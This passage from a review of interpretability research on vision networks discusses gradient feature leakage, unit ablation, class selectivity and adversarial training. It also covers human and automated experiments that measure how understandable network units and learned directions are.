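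Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' maps highlighted the patch because a digit *could* have appeared there, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch, which fits this explanation. These networks had learned to rely on the digit's position, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, when the digit moved to the bottom block.

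A simplified version shows how leakage arises. Let each image be a list of ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A classifier can label every image correctly by the sign of the sum of the first five numbers. The gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions for every image, so it doesn't show which position holds the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is equal on the five useful positions and zero on the rest. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

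Such a gradient correctly describes what would happen if the input changed, since raising the value at one of the four empty positions would raise the total. But the prediction does not rely on those positions in this image, and setting them to zero has no effect because they are already zero. The mistake is reading the gradient as a list of the pixels that support the prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the leakage makes sense as a description of possible changes, but argue that users of attribution maps would misread it.

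Adversarial training removes the leakage in this example, possibly because leakage lets an attack change the answer through the empty positions. Suppose the attack can change each of the five numbers by up to 0.35, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. If the signal is 1, the attack can lower the total by $5\times0.35=1.75$, to $-0.75$, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. A robust classifier could instead set any number between $-0.35$ and $0.35$ to zero and move the others 0.35 closer to zero. The attack then has no effect through the empty positions and can lower the signal only to 0.65, which still counts as 0.30, so the answer stays right. This classifier's gradient is 1 at the signal and zero elsewhere, and the robust network in the experiment likewise highlighted the signal. How adversarial training reduces leakage in deep networks trained on photographs is still an open question.

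### Removing units

Removing a unit is simpler than removing pixels, since one only has to hold its output at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to test the common assumption that the most selective units are the most important. They defined the class selectivity of a unit as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

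where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all the other classes. The result is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

Morcos and his co-authors removed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by the effect on the loss. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective units were also no more important than others in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or visualising the images that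 activate them most, may be misleading.

However, their index and Network Dissection measure different things. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, five of them vehicles, and a unit responds to wheels with an average activation of 5 for each vehicle class and 0 for the rest. Then $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is $20/9$, and the selectivity is only 0.38, even though the unit is a perfect wheel detector. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features and that their results may not extend to it.

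Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which is that the overall loss can hide a large effect on a few classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Because overall accuracy is the average over all classes, these two account for about half of the overall drop. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

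For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit caused a drop of over 10 points for at least one class. The largest of 365 changes, one per class, will usually be sizeable even for an unremarkable unit, so this figure means little without a baseline. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in the Network Dissection experiments, and found that this hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. They also removed several units in turn, choosing each one to hurt a given class as much as possible. The drop for that class averaged about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

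Zhou's team confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, so the two papers agree on the measurements. However, removing units with higher class selectivity did more damage to accuracy on the class each unit affected most. How closely a unit matched a labelled concept also predicted this damage, though less strongly, perhaps because a unit for a concept such as wheels contributes to many classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

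### The units behind a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined unit removal with Network Dissection. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all others, measured on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%.

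For ski resorts, the four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing groups of units:

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The network thus relies almost entirely on 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and removing them has little effect on the other classes. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

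Bau and colleagues chose units whose individual removal hurt the model's performance, so it is unsurprising that removing them together hurt it too. They ranked the units on training images and tested on new ones to guard against chance results. The more informative findings are that removing only a few units was enough to hurt performance and that those units' labels make sense for the scene. More generally, units that were among the four most important for many classes had a higher IoU with their concept than units that mattered to one class or none.

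A more direct test of a label is to choose units by their label and predict what changing them will do. The same paper does this with a generative network that produces pictures of churches. Bau's team removed the 20 units that best matched "tree" by IoU. The area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed, with walls and windows appearing where trees had covered them. This effect matched the label, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must have produced it. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on what surrounds it in the picture. An equally direct test on a classifier would be to remove the "snow" units, chosen by label alone, and check whether accuracy falls most on snowy scenes.

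Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks on the scene classifier. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while units for beds, heads and sofas responded more in parts of the image that contained none of these objects. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the target class. This adds to Dong and colleagues' finding that unit labels fail under attack. The bed unit's label is wrong for the altered image, but the unit still helps to explain the prediction because the network uses it to predict "bedroom".

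### Training for or against selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out two problems. Another unit may do the same work, so that removing one has no effect. And the rest of the network developed with the unit in place, so even a large effect does not show that training could not have found another solution. They therefore added a term to the training loss,

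$$L - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units in the network. A positive $\alpha$ makes units more selective and a negative one makes them less so.

Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, accuracy rose by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity above its usual level lowered accuracy in every network, even when the increase was small.

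Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had simply moved from single units to directions that mix several units, as in a rotated layer. They searched for the mixtures with the highest selectivity and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that the class selectivity of single neurons may be a misleading guide to how networks work. That seems too strong if the aim is to explain a particular network. Leavitt and Morcos show that networks *can* classify images without class-selective units, but Zhou and colleagues show that ordinary networks use the selective units they have. If a network recognises bedrooms using a bed unit, that unit belongs in the explanation, even if another network can recognise them without one. The earlier caution about the index also applies here, because a network with no class-selective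 units could still have units for wheels or windows.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data, which experiments on finished networks would miss. It also describes another finding by Leavitt and Morcos, that training for class selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, while training against it made them more resistant to natural disturbances. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' adversarially trained network had far fewer units named after its classes than the standard one. Robustness and the number of class units can therefore increase together or change in opposite directions, depending on the training method.

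### Visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisations need a separate test because they can look convincing without being checked against real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns that they can be unreliable. For example, someone could build a network with a switch that detects whether the input looks like a photograph, so that a unit responds to dogs in photographs and to stripes in anything else. An optimiser that starts from random noise will probably never trigger the switch, so it will produce a clear picture of stripes even though the unit responds to dogs in photographs.

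Engstrom and colleagues' checks on robust networks offer some protection against this, since a unit with such a switch would probably have produced different pictures from different starting images. But comparing the pictures only with the photographs that activate a unit most leaves out its other responses. Even a picture that describes a unit correctly doesn't show that the unit affects the prediction.

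### What passing and failing mean

For attribution maps, failing a test is usually more informative than passing one. If a map stays nearly the same when the network loses everything it has learned, it can't show what the network learned, however closely it resembles the image. If the map changes, it might be a good explanation or just noise.

If removing a hidden unit makes the network much worse at recognising bedrooms, the network was using that unit. If nothing happens, the unit may be useless, or another unit may do the same job. Even a large effect doesn't show that the unit's label is right, because removing a bed unit wrongly labelled "sofa" would do the same damage. To test the label properly, researchers have to use it to predict the effect, as with the tree units.

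Weight randomisation tests a method of making maps rather than a network, so it can't show whether a robust network is easier to interpret than a standard one. Shah and colleagues did compare networks, and found that gradients were more faithful in robust ones. Morcos, Zhou, Bau and their co-authors did not remove units from adversarially trained networks. Chen and colleagues did, but only to learn which units helped with shape or texture. So there is good evidence that adversarial training makes gradients more faithful, but no comparable evidence yet on whether it makes the names given to units a better guide to what the network uses.

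## Experiments with people

Researchers test whether an explanation helps people by showing it to them and asking them to predict something about the network. Most of the experiments relevant to adversarial training concern hidden units. In one of them, people judged units from both a robust network and a standard one.

### Picking the image that activates a unit

Engstrom and colleagues concluded from their own impression of feature visualisations that robust units are easier to recognise. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a task that can show whether such impressions are wrong.

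In each trial, a participant sees two panels of nine reference images, which are either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The images in one panel activate a unit of GoogLeNet very strongly, and those in the other activate it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appear between the panels, and the participant picks the one that also activates the unit strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

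In the first experiment, ten people were right in 82% of trials with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. The gap in accuracy between visualisations and photographs was wider in a second experiment with 23 people (72% versus 91%), and it remained when participants saw only one activating image (64% versus 73%). Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the visualisations.

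The task favours photographs in one respect, because the two images participants choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that feature visualisations, which can take any form, are supposed to capture a unit's preference more precisely.

People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't, so later researchers could recruit crowdworkers. Units that other researchers had chosen for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. Participants found some visualisations intuitive and others exhausting. They tended to do well when the reference images showed a clear shape or part of an object, and badly when the images were diverse. But Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that a participant had found the right photograph,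 so a person can evidently pass the test without being able to say what the unit responds to.

Borowski and colleagues made every design choice to keep the task as easy as possible, so their results give an upper limit on how helpful the reference images are. They also warn that the task does not show how helpful the images would be for other purposes, such as comparing networks, though the next large study used the task for that purpose.

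### Nine networks, one of them robust

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) mainly asked whether bigger networks and bigger datasets make units easier to understand. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They added a robust ResNet-50 because earlier work, including Engstrom and colleagues' paper, had suggested that robustness improves feature visualisations.

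The main comparison used 84 randomly chosen units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. With some extra conditions, the whole study covered 767 units and 133,310 trials. The main results use only the 76,000 trials that passed all the quality checks, which excluded people who rushed, missed obvious answers or took part twice.

Researchers had developed the usual feature visualisation settings on GoogLeNet, and these worked badly on other networks. Zimmermann and his co-authors therefore adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the variety of the pictures for each unit. They left the two vision transformers out of this part because they had no feature visualisation method they trusted for those models.

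With feature visualisations, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did significantly better on it than on every other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Photographs helped people far more than feature visualisations did, even for the robust network.

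The experiments confirm Engstrom and colleagues' impression of the pictures, but not the further conclusion that the units are easier to understand. If adversarial training had made the units' behaviour on ordinary images much simpler, people should also have found the units easier to understand from photographs. The results fit the more modest explanation that less noisy gradients give better pictures of units that are about as hard to understand as before.

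Zimmermann and his co-authors could have missed a small improvement, however. They chose the number of units to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, which they regarded as the smallest that matters in practice. Chen and colleagues estimated that adversarial training shifts about 10% of a ResNet-50's units towards colours and textures. Even if people's accuracy on all of those units had risen from 80% to 100%, the network's average would have risen by only 2 points.

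The scores of about 80% also make the units look better understood than they are. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme photographs for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. The strongly activating photograph now came from around the top 1% of a unit's range instead of the very top. People did much worse, and with feature visualisations they were close to guessing. CLIP-Dissect's labels have a similar weakness. Nobody ran the harder task on the robust network, so its advantage may hold only for the most extreme images.

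When people were shown photographs, their more confident answers were more often right for almost every network, but with feature visualisations this was true for two networks at most.

### A score that replaces the participants

The study of nine networks cost about 12,000 US dollars, and testing every unit of GoogLeNet in the same way would have cost about twice as much. Researchers therefore looked for a way to replace the participants. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an early step from human to simulated experiments. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

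Their method relies on DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the reference images that activate the unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it least. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two photographs to choose between, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The estimated probability of a right answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),$$

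where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for zero. Suppose the activating photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the activating references and 0.3 to the others, while the second photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket comes to $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so the right answer is the likelier one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the probability responds, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had judged. The average of $p$ over 20 trials is the unit's *machine interpretability score*.

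Across the conditions of the earlier study, the scores correlated at 0.98 with people's results. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated as the best possible, given how few people had judged each unit. To test whether the scores could predict results for new units, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units from both GoogLeNet and the standard ResNet-50, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

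Because they didn't need human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units, which people would hardly understand at all, while the best units were about equally interpretable in all the networks.

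The robust ResNet-50 appears to rank a little below the standard one. This is weak evidence, because most networks have similar averages and the discussion of the ranking does not compare the two. But it agrees with the human results, since the ranking uses photographs as references, and people clearly preferred the robust network only with feature visualisations.

The scores also changed during training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was above chance before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. It peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, a high score partly reflects the simplicity of what a unit detects. Having many colour units adds little to a network's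 score in Network Dissection, but each of those units could get a perfect score in the forced-choice task.

### Units compared with learned directions

All these comparisons focus on understanding single units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find directions that mix several units easier to understand than single units. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained normally.

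They found the directions by matrix factorisation, a simpler relative of the sparse autoencoder. Let $A$ be a table with one row per image and one column per unit, containing the activations. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction that combines units in fixed proportions, and $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in each image. Colin and colleagues preferred this factorization to a sparse autoencoder because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which a layer with a ReLU cannot produce because its activations are never negative. They also consider the factorization more stable.

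The researchers started with 80 units in each network and derived a matching direction for each. Every participant saw either units or directions and picked between two photographs, as in the earlier studies. Participants did better with directions in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

The comparison between the two networks also changed. Tests on single units hid the difference between them, but with directions the ResNet-50 was clearly the more interpretable. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction follows a single unit, using Hoyer sparsity, which Lunk and colleagues also applied to gradients. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ units it is

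$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}.$$

In a layer with four units, the direction $(1,0,0,0)$ scores 1, $(1,1,0,0)$ scores about 0.59 and $(1,1,1,1)$ scores 0. The ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units than the VGG-16's, so its concepts were harder to see in single units. However, people recognised them more easily once the factorisation had separated them.

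The same thing could distort a comparison between a robust network and a standard one. The 2023 study tested only units, and a test with directions might favour either network.

Learned directions may not always be easier to understand than a layer's original units. In a first trial of their automated score on two kinds of sparse autoencoder, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic advantage over the original units. That trial used different directions and no participants, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with people.

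### Right answers from uninformative images

Two years later, the same group questioned the forced-choice task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that a participant can succeed by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the images that activate the unit least all show corn, and one of the two photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer.

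To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show almost nothing about the unit, so people who relied on their understanding of the unit should have been right half the time. For the ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above 50%.

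In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin's group subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, since the transformer is further above its baseline. But subtraction is only one possible correction. Suppose people understand the unit in a share $k$ of the trials and do no better than the baseline $b$ in the rest. Their accuracy is then $k+(1-k)b$, and solving for $k$ gives the last column:

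| Network | Original task (%) | Uninformative references (%) | Difference (points) | Share of trials understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80 | 53.6 | 26.4 | 56.9 |

With this correction, the two networks score almost the same. The reversal is therefore less certain than the more general point that a 3-point difference between two networks in this task may have nothing to do with how well people understand their units.

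The robust ResNet-50 had a larger advantage, but only with feature visualisations, and no one has measured a baseline for it. In that condition, the references that activate a unit least are also synthetic pictures, and adversarial training might make them clearer too. The pictures would then be better, but some of the advantage could come from people using them to work out what a unit does not respond to and answering by elimination.

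### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin's group replaced the forced choice with two tasks that don't give participants a wrong option to rule out. Both use sparse autoencoders trained on a vision transformer's final representation, with ten times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. For each of 559 ImageNet images, the researchers selected the three latents that mattered most to the model's prediction. A participant sees a feature visualisation of one latent, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and RISE heat maps showing where it is active in each photograph.

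In the *where* task, the participant clicks on the place in a new image where the feature should appear. The score depends on the heat map of that image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

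If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with a higher value than 35% scores 0.25. Someone who clicked on random pixels would average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below average. That is 0.40 in this example, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance, so the chance level still varies a little with the shape of the heat map. A person who ignored the hints and always clicked on the most obvious object might also do well, so the control with uninformative images would be just as useful here.

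In the *what* task, the participant describes the feature in a short phrase and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and small crops showing where the feature is most active in the nine photographs. Descriptions of the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

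The six models were two supervised transformers, trained on images with class labels, and four foundation models, which researchers train on large collections for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The results come from 377 people and about 13,400 responses, and the scores are medians except for confidence, which is an average:

| Model | Where (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
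|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. People can therefore be confident that they understand a feature even when their answers don't support that confidence.

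The size of the gap depends on the attribution method used to make the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the smaller supervised model. The order of the supervised and foundation models was steadier in the *what* task, where ViT-B beat all four foundation models no matter which of seven models was used to score plausibility.

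The choice of features may also favour supervised models, because the researchers picked the latents that mattered most for predicting ImageNet classes. A model trained with class labels may well have latents close to those classes, and people can easily name and point to a dog. Such a latent may add little information beyond the predicted label, as with the dog units in Khan and colleagues' small network.

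### Which models have features that people understand

Colin's group found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on three other tasks, and concluded that interpretability and capability are largely independent. But with only six models, even a strong correlation can fail to reach significance. For classifying ImageNet images, the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60, close to the correlation of about −0.5 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found across 835 networks. The larger sample suggests that more accurate models tend to be somewhat harder to understand.

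The best predictor of a model's scores in the two tasks was how concentrated its features are. Colin and colleagues measured this by applying Hoyer sparsity to the heat maps, which gives a high value to a feature active in one small area and a low value to one active all over the image. Models with more concentrated features had higher scores in both tasks, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. This makes intuitive sense, since a small active area shows a viewer where to look. But in the 2023 study, which tested for a similar pattern among individual units, the contrast within a unit's activation map hardly predicted whether people understood it. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and a relation between the averages of six models need not hold across individual features.

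They also tested whether a model that resembles people has features that people understand, and considered three kinds of resemblance:

- **Attention:** whether the image regions that matter to the model are those that people attend to.
- **Fine similarity:** whether the model agrees with people about small differences, such as which of two butterfly species looks more like a third.
- **Coarse similarity:** whether it agrees about broad categories, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass.

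Only coarse similarity was associated with higher scores. Its correlations with the three measures were about 0.85 and significant on one dataset, but between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant on a second. Attention had correlations between 0.14 and 0.30, and fine similarity showed no consistent relation. A model can attend to the same parts of an image as people do and still encode something there that people can't understand.

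One argument for adversarial training is that robust versions of CLIP and DINO came closer to people in a test of image similarity. But that test resembles the fine judgements, which had no clear relation to whether people understood a model's features, so the result is weak evidence that a robust model's hidden features are easier to understand. The six models did not include a robust one, and Colin and colleagues list robustness among the factors that might matter.

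They also say that Network Dissection conflates interpretability with alignment to concepts, and cite these results as support. The results do not test that claim directly, because none of the three kinds of resemblance involves labelled concepts. Still, alignment and interpretability can differ, since people might not recognise a concept that a unit only just matches, and they can recognise concepts that Broden lacks. The most direct test would be to compare Network Dissection's scores with people's scores for the same units, in both a robust and a standard network.

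### Attribution maps and predictions

In a 2021 experiment, which Colin and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of an image, would change a unit's activation. Feature visualisations could improve their predictions, but had only a limited advantage over photographs. The task tested people's understanding of cause and effect within the network, which goes beyond recognising what a unit responds to, but it did not test whether they could predict the network's label.

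For attribution maps, researchers more often ask people about the model's label. In a task called forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's answer. If a map marks the snow behind a husky, for instance, a participant might guess that the network labels the image "wolf". Borowski and colleagues reviewed experiments on explanations of model decisions up to 2020, covering text and tables as well as images. Experiments that found a benefit slightly outnumbered those with unclear or negative results. Researchers compare methods only within a study, so the results of different studies do not give an overall ranking of methods.

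The same review mentions an experiment in which automatic measures of explanation quality failed to match people's rankings. This is a reason for caution about Insertion, Deletion and the localisation scores, which supply most of the numerical comparisons between the maps of robust and standard networks. Colin and colleagues' finding about attention is a further reason for caution about the localisation scores. These reward a map for highlighting the object, which is usually where people look too, but across the six transformers, agreement with where people look did little to predict whether people understood the features.

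Colin's group argue in the 2024 paper that attribution methods show where the important pixels are but often not what the network detects there. A robust network's gradient might trace a dog's outline whether the network relies on the shape of the dog's head or the colour of its coat. If it relies on colour, a viewer who assumed it was shape could wrongly predict the network's response to a dog of another colour, even with a clear map.

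None of the experiments described here tested whether the clearer maps of robust networks help people. Such a test would have to show participants saliency maps from both robust and non-robust networks and ask them to predict each network's answers, including its mistakes. It would also have to account for accuracy, because someone who always guesses the correct label will predict the more accurate network better without looking at any map.
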